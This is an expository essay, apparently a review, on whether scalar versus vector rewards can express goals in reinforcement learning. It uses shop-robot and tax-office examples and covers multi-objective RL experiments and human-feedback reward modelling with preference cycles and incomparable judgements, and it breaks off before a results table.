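In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the two-state task with a vector reward and no extra memory. In the shop, the robot would receive (1, −1) for putting out coffee and (0, 0) for tea. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 in the first component and at least −8 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first total is 0 for tea–tea, 4.74 for tea–coffee, 5.26 for coffee–tea and 10 for coffee–coffee. The second total is the negative of the first, so only the two correct policies, tea–coffee and coffee–tea, pass.

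Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some vector Markov reward with minimum totals picks out that set, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The vector never needs more entries than there are unacceptable policies. A scalar reward with a single minimum total fails whenever some mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as some mixture of unacceptable ones. This happens in the shop, where an equal mixture of the acceptable policies has the same frequencies as an equal mixture of the unacceptable ones.

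However, in the shop the second entry is always the negative of the first, so the vector contains no more information than one number. The difference comes from the rule, which sets both a floor and a ceiling on the coffee total, whereas an ordinary agent would maximise it. The rule also applies to averages, so a robot that picks tea or coffee at random on every visit passes with an average total of 5, even though it often leaves the same product on both shelves.

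Miura suggests that such tasks violate independence, whereas Bowling and colleagues say they violate the fifth condition. Both can be right, because they treat different things as outcomes. If only the frequency of each action in each state counts, an equal mixture of the acceptable policies is the same as an equal mixture of the unacceptable ones, so independence rules out preferring both acceptable policies to both unacceptable ones. If whole histories count, the two mixtures are different lotteries. Assigning a utility of 1 to each acceptable sequence and 0 to any other then satisfies independence and violates only the fifth condition.

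Subramani and colleagues compared vectors and scalars more generally. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms, they checked whether one could express every ranking of policies that the other could. A scalar reward can express exactly as much as a vector if designers may apply any function to each run's total before averaging.

The proof chooses the rewards so that no two runs have the same total. In the shop, the designers could give 1 for tea and 2 for coffee, with a discount factor of 0.1. A run that starts tea, coffee, tea, coffee then has a total that starts 1.212, and the digits list the drinks in order. The function can therefore give each run whatever utility the designers want. It would be a bad choice for training an agent, since a tiny change in the total could completely change the utility. But its existence shows that vectors are more convenient here, not more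 expressive.

Vectors express more than scalars when the function applies to the averages. To get the full benefit, designers may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean eight rewards even in the shop example.

### Failures that memory does and does not repair

Skalse and Abate prove that a multi-objective task has a scalar Markov reward over the same states only if the task can be expressed as a weighted sum of the objectives. They apply this to rules such as ranking policies by their lowest average return on any objective, or by how many objectives have an average return that reaches a target. As in the example of the two mines, more memory helps with a worst-result rule only if the rule applies to each run rather than to averages.

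The same distinction applies to attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express a curved utility function of the return. If that function is a square root, as in the parcel example, the first parcel adds 1 to utility and the hundredth adds about 0.05. But a robot that tracks how many parcels it has delivered can receive exactly those amounts as rewards.

Penalties for variance are harder. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its score is its average total minus four times the variance. Always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while taking the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. To get the higher score, the agent has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth condition and recommend a larger state. That is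 enough to make the right policy optimal.

But the penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 1 scores higher than a certain total of 0. If we replace each with a fair coin flip between that total and 0, the first scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the second still scores 0, so the order reverses. No reward can reproduce that ranking, whatever the state includes.

Adding memory also can't capture some rules about endless runs. Subramani and colleagues study reward machines, which add a finite memory to the state and let the reward depend on it, much like the shop robot's memory of the last product. They show that, with such a reward, a small change in policy changes the discounted return only slightly. Suppose the owner cares only about the probability that the robot never drops a jar. Over an endless run, a robot with any fixed chance above zero of a drop on each visit will almost certainly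 drop one, so all such robots are equally bad and only a perfect one is better. To match this ranking, the return would have to stay the same as the chance falls and then jump when it reaches zero, which a gradually changing return can't do. This matters less for real robots, which make a limited number of visits.

Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. In their example, the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks. Adding a record of past actions doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether the way back is open. Designers who know the building can mark the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. This penalty is an ordinary Markov reward, but it will be wrong once somebody locks another door.

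### The price of a larger state

"No reward exists" can therefore mean two things. For the shop, the two discount factors and the square-root utility, it means that no reward exists over a particular description of the state. Two people who disagree about whether scalar reward can express the shop owner's wishes may agree on every fact about the robot and differ only over whether its state may include the last product. For variance penalties and rules about averages, it means that no reward exists however much we add to the state.

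Even when a larger state works, it makes learning harder. The shop robot now has five states instead of two (each shelf after tea or after coffee, and the left shelf at the start) and 32 deterministic policies instead of four. That increase is small, but a task that depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the past could turn each state into 1,024. An agent that learns each state separately would need experience of all of them. The weights in Pitis's repair can take so many values that an agent would have to generalise from some values to others.

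The designers also have to know which part of the past matters. Many methods for learning rewards from people fit a Markov reward. If the shop owner compares pairs of runs for such a method, the owner will prefer tea–coffee to tea–tea and coffee–tea to coffee–coffee. The method can't fit both answers with one reward for each shelf and product, and more comparisons won't help until somebody adds the previous product to the method's input.

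## A user whose priorities are undecided or change

The shop owner knew exactly which arrangements were acceptable, and the difficulty was finding a reward that expressed them. Other users haven't settled what they want. Suppose a tax office trains an agent to handle late returns. The office cares about justice (here, treating like cases alike) and mercy (sparing people in hardship). It may have no view on how much mercy would make up for a loss of justice. Or it may have a definite view that the agent's trainers don't know yet, or that will change when a new director arrives. Only the first case is a counterexample to the representation claim, but the other two give designers a practical reason to keep a vector.

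### Neither better nor equal

Suppose a strict policy scores 8 for justice and 2 for mercy, a lenient one scores 5 and 6, and the office can't say that either is better. The office may be indifferent, which the completeness axiom allows, or its preferences may be incomplete. A small improvement to one policy can rule out indifference. Suppose a minor change raises the strict policy to (8.5, 2), and the office prefers this version to the original. If it had found the original exactly as good as the lenient policy, it should now prefer the improved version to the lenient one. If it still can't choose, it wasn't indifferent, and its preferences are incomplete.

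The test separates a missing preference from indifference, but not from ignorance of one's own preference, because an office that has a definite view but hasn't worked it out would also hesitate after the improvement. This matters to designers because more questions can help an office work out a preference it already has, but can't uncover one that doesn't exist.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops the completeness axiom, which says that people can compare any two alternatives. He thought this was perhaps the most questionable of their axioms, because real people don't satisfy it and it is hard to accept even as an ideal. One of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

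Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single utility function with a set of them. Suppose the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does, and preferences over lotteries meet the standard axioms apart from completeness. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

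The utilities have to agree, and where they disagree, the person has no preference.

Suppose the tax office is undecided between two weighted sums, and let U contain both. One puts a weight of 0.8 on justice and 0.2 on mercy, and the other puts 0.4 on justice and 0.6 on mercy. The same U could also describe two officials who disagree.

| Policy | (Justice, mercy) | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
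| Strict | (8, 2) | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Improved strict | (8.5, 2) | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Lenient | (5, 6) | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Halfway | (6, 3) | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The improved strict policy beats the original on both scores, but neither version beats the lenient policy on both, so this office behaves as the small-improvement test describes. The office can still reject the halfway policy, because the strict policy beats it on both scores. A comparison objective by objective would keep the halfway policy, because it is more merciful than the strict one.

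Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense, although different sets can represent the same preferences. Adding a weight of 0.6 to this set would not change the preferences it represents, because any option that wins at both 0.4 and 0.8 also wins at every weight in between.

No single number can represent these preferences. It would have to rank strict and lenient or give them the same value, and if it gave them the same value, the improved strict policy would have a higher value than lenient. A vector with one entry for each of the two scores can represent them, as long as the agent counts one option as better only when it Pareto-dominates the other.

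### The agent still has to act

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make incompleteness their main example of what the reward hypothesis leaves out. A designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, including completeness. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. They also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. They recommend only that researchers know which restrictions they accept when they choose a reward, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

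Some of these examples are weaker than others. Chang's stick and ball become comparable once someone specifies the respect in which to compare them, and a designer normally specifies the agent's purpose. People choose between a walk and breakfast without a common measure of value, and the utility theorem doesn't require one. Justice and mercy are a stronger example, since the office knows what the decision is about and still has no ranking.

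A defender of scalar reward can reply that the agent must do something when a late return arrives. Designers could average the two scores, which gives 5.9 for improved strict, 5.6 for strict, 5.4 for lenient and 4.8 for halfway. This ranking agrees with every preference the office has. One number is therefore good enough to guide action, because an agent that maximises the average never picks one option when the office prefers another.

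But the average also ranks strict above lenient, and the office has not ranked the two. The average amounts to a weight of 0.6 on justice. A weight of 0.5 would fit the office's preferences equally well and put lenient ahead, 5.5 to 5. Whoever picks the weight settles a question that the office left open, and the reward doesn't show that it was open. An agent that keeps both scores can detect that they rank the two options differently and pass the case to an official.

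Vamplew and colleagues propose something similar for agents that meet trade-offs nobody foresaw. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should hand the decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report the decision for review. So the reply is right that an agent must act, but asking for help is sometimes an available action.

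Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to a worse policy. Suppose an agent runs the improved strict policy and accepts any change the office doesn't object to. It could switch to lenient, since the office doesn't prefer improved strict to lenient, and then to the original strict policy, since the office doesn't prefer lenient to that. It would end up with a policy that is worse on both scores than the one it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but then it has to remember what it gave up. An agent that maximises a fixed number can't end up with a worse policy in this way.

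Part of the disagreement is verbal. If "preference" means whatever an agent's choices reveal, an agent with a settled rule for acting has a preference wherever it has to choose. But the office can lack preferences, however decisively its agent acts, if the word means what the office judges to be better. Both sides can accept that the agent will choose and that the office has no ranking. They can still disagree about whether designers should supply a ranking in advance, which is a practical question about who ought to decide.

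### Weights that arrive after training

Now suppose the office does have a definite view. The current director puts a weight of 0.8 on justice, so the strict policy is better, 6.8 to 5.2. A new director puts the weight at 0.4, so the lenient policy is better, 5.6 to 4.4. The figures are the same as before, but only one weight applies at a time, so a single number represents what the office wants at any moment.

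An agent that kept the vectors (8, 2) and (5, 6) can multiply them by the new weights and switch policies at once. It can also calculate that it should switch when the weight on justice falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that stored only 6.8 and 5.2 can't do either, because those numbers would be the same if the policies were worth (6.8, 6.8) and (5.2, 5.2), in which case the strict policy would remain better under every weight.

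Besides storing vectors, the agent must learn more than one policy. If it has learned only the strict policy, it can calculate that strict is now worth 4.4 but has nothing better to switch to. Multi-policy learning therefore learns a set of policies that contains at least one optimal policy for every possible weighting. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) calls this a coverage set. If the table lists all the available policies except the improved one, strict and lenient form a coverage set, because halfway is never the best.

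When Vamplew and colleagues argue that vectors adapt better, they are referring to multi-policy learning, which they say "cannot readily be achieved" by an agent that observes only a scalar. They expect priorities to change over the life of any system that people use for long, and doubt that people will specify those priorities correctly the first time.

Two common ways to learn so many policies are to train several separate policies or to train a single network that takes the weights as an input. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the single network a "single-policy" approach, but *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) uses that term only for methods that must be given the weights before learning begins.

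### The scalar reply: let the agent see the weights

A defender of scalar reward can use the single network to answer. At the start of each training run, the designers draw a weight at random and include it in the agent's observation. At every step they give the agent one number, the weighted sum of that step's objectives. This is an ordinary scalar reward, and it is Markov because the state now includes the weight. An agent that learns to maximise it has learned what to do under each weighting, so when the new director arrives, somebody only has to change the input from 0.8 to 0.4.

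The idea dates back to at least 2012, when researchers added the weights to the state to learn values for every weighted sum at once, according to *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. If the agent can't see which applies, its best option is the strict policy, which is worth 5.6 on average. If it can see the weight, it earns 6.8 half the time and 5.6 the other half, which averages 6.2, a gain of 0.6. Averaging over the weights is legitimate here because one of them is the office's actual weight and the agent doesn't know which. The undecided office had no actual weight, so averaging attributed a preference to it that it didn't have.

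The method also works for some utilities that are not weighted sums. With a weighted sum, a tiny change in the weight around 0.57 makes the best policy jump from (8, 2) to (5, 6). *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies a smooth nonlinear utility instead. It proves that, under mild conditions and in environments small enough to list every state, each preference has exactly one best vector of returns, which changes gradually as the preference does.

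None of this contradicts Vamplew and colleagues, who described an agent that observes only a scalar. The agent in the reply also observes the weights. To reward it correctly under many weightings, somebody has to measure justice and mercy separately during training. The two sides can agree on all of that. Whether an agent learns better if it also sees the separate measurements is an empirical question.

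### Two encodings of one preference

To state what is left, it is useful to separate, as Abel and Ho do, the preference a goal representation expresses from what it makes easy to compute. Wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more are roughly the same goal, but the second is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. A reinforcement learning agent that predicts the full range of possible returns expresses the same preferences as one that predicts only the average, but the extra detail can help it generalise.

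As long as the weight on justice stays at 0.8, the vectors (8, 2) and (5, 6) express the same preference between the two policies as the numbers 6.8 and 5.2. But only the vectors allow a quick switch if the weight changes. An agent that sees the weights and the vector rewards can also have the same goal, under every weighting, as one that sees the weights and a scalar reward. The undecided office's set of two utilities and their average, however, express different preferences, so replacing one with the other changes the meaning.

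Abel and Ho also explain why an agent can't simply store a few policies and average them. In their example, a rat can reach a big cheese by a route that passes a small blue cheese or by another that passes a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three. Similarly, an agent that has learned one policy for justice and another for mercy can't find a good compromise by averaging their actions. It has to combine the rewards and work out a new policy.

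Vectors also let the agent reuse experience. Suppose one step earns a reward of 0.8 while the weight on justice is 0.8. The underlying vector could be (1, 0) or (0, 4). If the weight fell to 0.4, the first would be worth 0.4 and the second 2.4. The agent can't tell which applies from the 0.8 alone, so it needs a record of the vector to rescore the step for a new weighting.

Having the vectors doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will use them. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a recent method, CAPQL, uses data gathered under one weighting to train for that weighting alone, and proposes relabelling the data so that it can be used for other weightings. Relabelling can backfire, though. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* describes a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps early in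 training. If the algorithm then replaces the weights the designers requested with the trade-off the robot achieved, the agent trains on a narrow range of weights and learns little about the rest.

### Gains and costs in recent experiments

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, measured what it costs to make one agent serve many weightings. They compared PPO, a standard scalar algorithm, with a version that takes the weights as input and estimates a separate value for each objective. They trained 30 agents per algorithm on each of three games, selected the best runs, and tested the conditioned agent on 30 weightings of three objectives. The expected utility over possible weightings was as follows.

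| Game | Plain PPO | With weights as input |
|---|---|---|
| Team battle game | 2.307 | 1.690 |
| Snake | 1.990 | 1.971 |
| Tetris | 5.680 | 5.817 |

Conditioning on the weights lowered the agent's score by about 27 per cent in the battle game and made little difference in the other two. These figures may overstate the conditioned agent's performance, because for each weighting the measure counts the best result the agent achieved at any point in the test, even if it produced that result in response to different weights.

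De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore also checked whether giving an objective more weight raised its return, using a rank correlation that is 1 if more weight always brings a higher return, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if more weight always brings a lower return. In Tetris, the three correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In the battle game, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect, at 0.06. In Snake, one objective reached 0.96, but the corpse reward had a correlation of −0.66, so more weight on it tended to lower its return. They suspect a flaw in how that reward was designed. Even when an agent takes weights as input, some of them can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one, so a user who turned up the weight on mercy might not get more mercy.

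When the weights do work, the agent's behaviour changes quickly. Halfway through one Tetris game, the researchers shifted the weights from dropping pieces quickly and making combos to rotating pieces. The agent soon began to rotate pieces far more often, without any retraining. This was a single illustrative game, but it counts against the claim in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) that existing multi-objective methods "break when preference weights shift online".

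A result from Teoh and colleagues looks worse for scalar reward. They trained agents on a simulated hopping robot while varying physical conditions such as how slippery the floor was. The scalar agent maximised a fixed formula that combined forward speed, a penalty for control effort and a bonus for not falling. Several vector agents learned policies for many weightings of their objectives, and the researchers scored these policies by the scalar agent's formula. In six test environments, several of the vector agents beat the scalar one by large margins. On a slippery floor, the successful policy put weight on torso height and stayed upright, while the successful policy on a normal floor leaned forward to go faster.

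The comparison favours the vector agents in one respect. For each environment, the researchers tested the vector agents' whole range of policies and then counted only the best result. They gave the scalar agent as many attempts, but all its attempts used the same learned behaviour. The experiment shows that having varied policies to choose from is valuable when conditions change. It doesn't show that one number failed to express the goal, since the researchers judged every agent by one number. Vector agents also generalised poorly by Teoh and colleagues' main measure, where 1 means matching the best known trade-offs in every environment. The best algorithm scored 0.66 on a simple lunar lander and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros.

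Reward-free learning provides evidence for the other side. In this approach, an agent explores without any reward and prepares for whatever scalar reward it is later given. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that unknown weights are a special case, because every weighting defines another scalar reward. Their method learns a compact code for reward functions and a policy that takes the code as input. Once a user picks the weights, the system scores a sample of past experience with the resulting reward, converts the scores into a code and follows the matching policy.

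On simulated robots with up to five objectives, this method matched or beat the leading multi-objective algorithms. Chen and colleagues then trained it and two strong competing algorithms on only a few weightings, which either put all the weight on one objective or weighted them all equally. Across the full range of weightings, the competing algorithms did notably worse, while the new method lost little. So an approach designed for arbitrary scalar rewards adapted to new weights better than methods designed for vectors. But the original reward-free algorithm had performed poorly on these tasks, and it needed the vector rewards during training to guide exploration and provide an extra learning signal. The best results came from using vector rewards to train for a goal expressed as a single number.

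Designers are also beginning to let a second learner choose the weights. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* separates an inner process that carries out a given preference from an outer one that learns what to prefer and when. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar division for a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked loads. The designers first train a policy that takes weights as input, then freeze it and train a separate network to set the weights as conditions change. That network updates the weights less often than the robot moves. It is penalized for abrupt changes, but less so when the robot receives a sudden new command. The changing priorities here govern the robot's moment-to-moment control, and somebody still has to decide what counts as setting them well.

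A new objective is harder to accommodate than a new weight. In the review cycle Vamplew and colleagues propose, a change of priorities only requires selecting another policy, while a new objective may require changing the system itself. If the tax office begins to care about how long people wait for a decision, neither (8, 2) nor 6.8 includes that. Chen and colleagues' method can sometimes handle a new objective, because it can score past experience by a new standard. After training on a hopping robot with two objectives, it performed well without retraining on versions that added others, such as jump height. The tax office could do the same only if its records show when each return came in and when the agent dealt with it.

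## Language models trained on many people's judgements

The tax office had one director at a time, and each director could state a weight. A company that trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, usually has neither advantage. It wants answers that people in general find good, but nobody can write a formula for that. So it pays people to compare answers, fits a score to their choices, and trains the model to produce answers that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, tries to satisfy the specification claim by learning the number instead of writing it down.

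### From comparisons to a score

Each worker sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A, and if A leads by 3, 95 per cent. We can also infer the lead from the choices. If two-thirds of people choose A, the odds are 2 to 1, so A's lead must be log 2, or about 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula.

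Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The same is true of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, but the differences are set in another way. The taxi's designers set theirs by saying which risks they would accept, whereas a Bradley–Terry difference reflects how reliably people choose one answer over another. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, and only 60 per cent prefer correct medical advice to a confident mistake. The differences are log 99 ≈ 4.6 and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the typo lowers the score about eleven times as much as the mistake does. People may have a scalar utility function in such a case, but the method has learned a different one.

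The company then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses a learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions maximise the expected score minus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

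The reward model assigns a number to the whole answer, so the shop robot's problem with Markov rewards doesn't arise here. The main difficulty is that the comparisons come from many people.

### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose the workers fall into three equal groups, and each group ranks three answers consistently. The numbers in brackets are utilities on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
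|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10) | B (9) | C (0) |
| 2 | B (10) | C (2) | A (0) |
| 3 | C (10) | A (5) | B (0) |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Each worker's preferences are transitive, but the majority's are not, so no scalar reward can reproduce the majority's preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 1780s.

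*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model cannot match the same two-thirds frequencies. To match them, it would have to score A above B by log 2, B above C by log 2, and C above A by log 2. These differences add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to 0. If workers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

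The result also depends on which comparisons the company collects. If nobody compares C with A, the reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly. It then scores A above C by 2 log 2 and predicts that 80 per cent of people will prefer A. Two-thirds actually prefer C, but the company could not detect the error from the data it collected.

A defender of scalar reward can reasonably reply to the cycle that the representation claim is about a single agent's preferences, not a majority's. Each worker has a scalar utility, and the company can have one too if it decides how to weigh the workers against each other. Under the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used to combine work and play, the company's utility must be a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. With equal weights, the totals in the table are 15 for A, 19 for B and 12 for C, so B is best even though two-thirds of the workers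 prefer A to B.

However, the company can't learn this scalar from the comparisons. If workers always choose the answer they prefer, group 1 chooses A over B whether it rates B at 9 or at 1, so the company gets the same data either way. It would have to ask how strongly people feel, and then decide whether one group's 10 is worth as much as another's. The reply preserves the representation claim, but the company still has a specification problem that more comparisons of the same kind won't solve.

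Another reply is that a tie is a reasonable verdict on three equal groups who disagree symmetrically. With tied scores, the penalty for drifting keeps the language model at its original probabilities for A, B and C. But Dong and colleagues note that several groups have proposed alternatives to Bradley–Terry because scalar rewards can't capture cyclic preferences. One of these is Nash learning from human feedback, which Doina Precup, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, helped to develop. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. A tied score permits that mixture but doesn't favour it over other mixtures, just as the right price for emissions gave the plant no reason to mix its batches.

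A vector with one entry per group would represent the workers' views without a cycle if one answer counted as better than another only when every group preferred it. But then none of the three answers would be better than another, so the company would still have to decide what the chatbot should say. The company could also give the reward model each user's group as an input, so each group gets its own scalar. That works for private conversations, but not for a single answer that everybody will read.

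### Does a richer reward model make disagreement worse?

Dong and colleagues' main result concerns the embedding, their term for the list of features that a reward model extracts from an answer before scoring it. Two answers with the same features must get the same score, so the embedding determines which disagreements the reward model can detect.

They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer in every pair. The loss is the average of −log of the probability assigned to each actual choice. They prove that the difference splits exactly into two parts:

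excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, while the agreement cost arises when no set of scores can match the frequencies of the preferences that remain visible.

In their example, answer A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it averages the two-thirds who prefer A to B with the one-third who prefer C to B and gets an even split. This leaves no visible disagreement, so the agreement cost is 0 and the whole excess loss is embedding loss. A reward model that uses both features can distinguish all three answers, so its embedding loss is 0, but it can't fit the cycle in the preferences, so the whole excess loss is agreement cost. If we draw pairs at random, allowing an answer to be paired with itself, the excess loss is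 about 0.038 in both cases.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared error in the predicted frequencies from merging answers. P is the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. The factor ℓ is the score gap corresponding to δ, log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). In the example, δ is 1/6 and ℓ is log 2. With one feature, e is about 0.0185 and P is 0, so the bound is 0.037. With both features, e is 0 and P is about 0.049, so the bound is 0.012. The bound is correct in both cases, but it falls by two-thirds while the true loss stays the same, so it is a poor guide to which embedding is better.

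Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data and on three sets of human preferences, which were ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgements of chatbot conversations. They embedded the real items with two pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As that number grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method still implies a score for each answer, based on how much more likely training has made that answer, so it has the same difficulty with cycles.

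They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. But if a larger embedding keeps all the features of a smaller one, as their theory assumes, a score can ignore the extra features, so adding features never raises the lowest loss that a perfectly fitted score can reach. Where the measured total did rise, the cause must be how the scores were fitted, the limits the theory places on them, or embeddings that did not keep the earlier features. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, for instance, the researchers used a fixed policy rather than refitting it for each size. A company that deliberately blurred its reward model's features would hide the disagreement among its workers without settling it.

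A positive agreement cost also doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Suppose 75 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 25 per cent rank them C, B, A. Three-quarters then prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and a scalar can represent this majority ranking. But Bradley–Terry can't match all three percentages. To match the two neighbouring pairs, A must score log 3 above B, and B log 3 above C, which implies that 90 per cent will prefer A to C. The best fit predicts about 68 per cent for each neighbouring pair and 82 per cent for A against C, which is wrong for all three pairs but still puts the answers in the right order. The error comes from the formula's assumption that everyone's choices come from the same scores plus random noise.

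The paper has another discouraging result, about repeated training, in which each round refits the reward model and then shifts the answers towards those with higher scores. The researchers prove that this process can settle only when all the answers it still produces have the same score. In a synthetic test of ten rounds, the total loss grew. Equal scores at the end need not be a failure, because if the score were right, a language model that gave only the best answers would leave the reward model with nothing to rank. The growing loss is more worrying, because it means the reward model gets worse at predicting people's choices among the answers the language model now gives.

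### When a judge declines to choose

A single worker's judgements can also fail to fit a scalar reward, as when one answer is safer, the other is more useful, and the worker can't say which is better overall. Standard methods have no label for this, and developers commonly discard such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep them in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Their judges choose among four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. They justify the last label with the theory of incomplete preferences developed by Aumann and by Dubra and colleagues.

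Their model extends Bradley–Terry to several objectives. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options, one for each of d objectives. Each label gets a score:

- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half the sum
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant β.

The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four labels' scores. Suppose there are two objectives, safety and usefulness, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first answer is ahead by 4 on both, the probability of "first better" is 94 per cent. If it is ahead by 4 on safety and behind by 4 on usefulness, the differences sum to 0 and have a standard deviation of 4, and the probability of "incomparable" is 78 per cent. If the answers are the same on both objectives, "equally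 good" is the most likely label, at 48 per cent.

The extra label makes learning harder. If a judge calls two answers incomparable, differences of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) explain the label equally well. The midpoint, (0, 0), explains it badly, because the judge would then probably have called the answers equally good. The loss therefore has two valleys with a hill between them, and an algorithm that moves downhill can end up in the wrong valley. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that behaves reasonably in such extreme cases has this problem when there are two or more objectives. The loss for ordinary Bradley–Terry has a single valley when the score is a weighted sum of known features. Drago and colleagues also bound the error at any point where the algorithm might stop. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another part depends on how often judges answer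 "incomparable" and does not shrink.

Even perfect knowledge of the judges' answers doesn't fully reveal the objectives. The sum of the objectives can be recovered under the paper's assumptions, which include sufficiently varied comparisons. With two objectives, the individual objectives can also be recovered, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. The guarantees about which policies are good compromises weaken at three objectives, and beyond three the authors call them vacuous, although a policy that is best for the sum can still be recovered. The evidence is mathematical, with a small grid world as an illustration, and no human judges took part.

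Defenders of scalar reward can point out that the judges' answers most reliably reveal a single number, the sum. But the sum, like the tax office's average, also ranks pairs that the judges declined to rank. If a judge answers "incomparable" sincerely, and not just out of haste or because the question was unclear, no scalar represents that judge's preferences. Unlike the cycle, this counterexample involves only one person, so defenders can't answer it by saying that a crowd has no preferences.

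### Attribute scores that improve a single score

Other researchers treat a single score as the goal and use several scores to learn it better. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that first learns to rate an answer on several attributes and then learns a gating layer that combines the ratings into one score.

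In a more direct test of what the ratings add, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, built a reward model with two outputs that share the same features. One output is a single score, trained on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The other is a list of ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, trained to match ratings that people or another AI system had given. They then measured how well each output picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test, and compared it with a model trained for that output alone. These are the average scores for a small model with two billion parameters:

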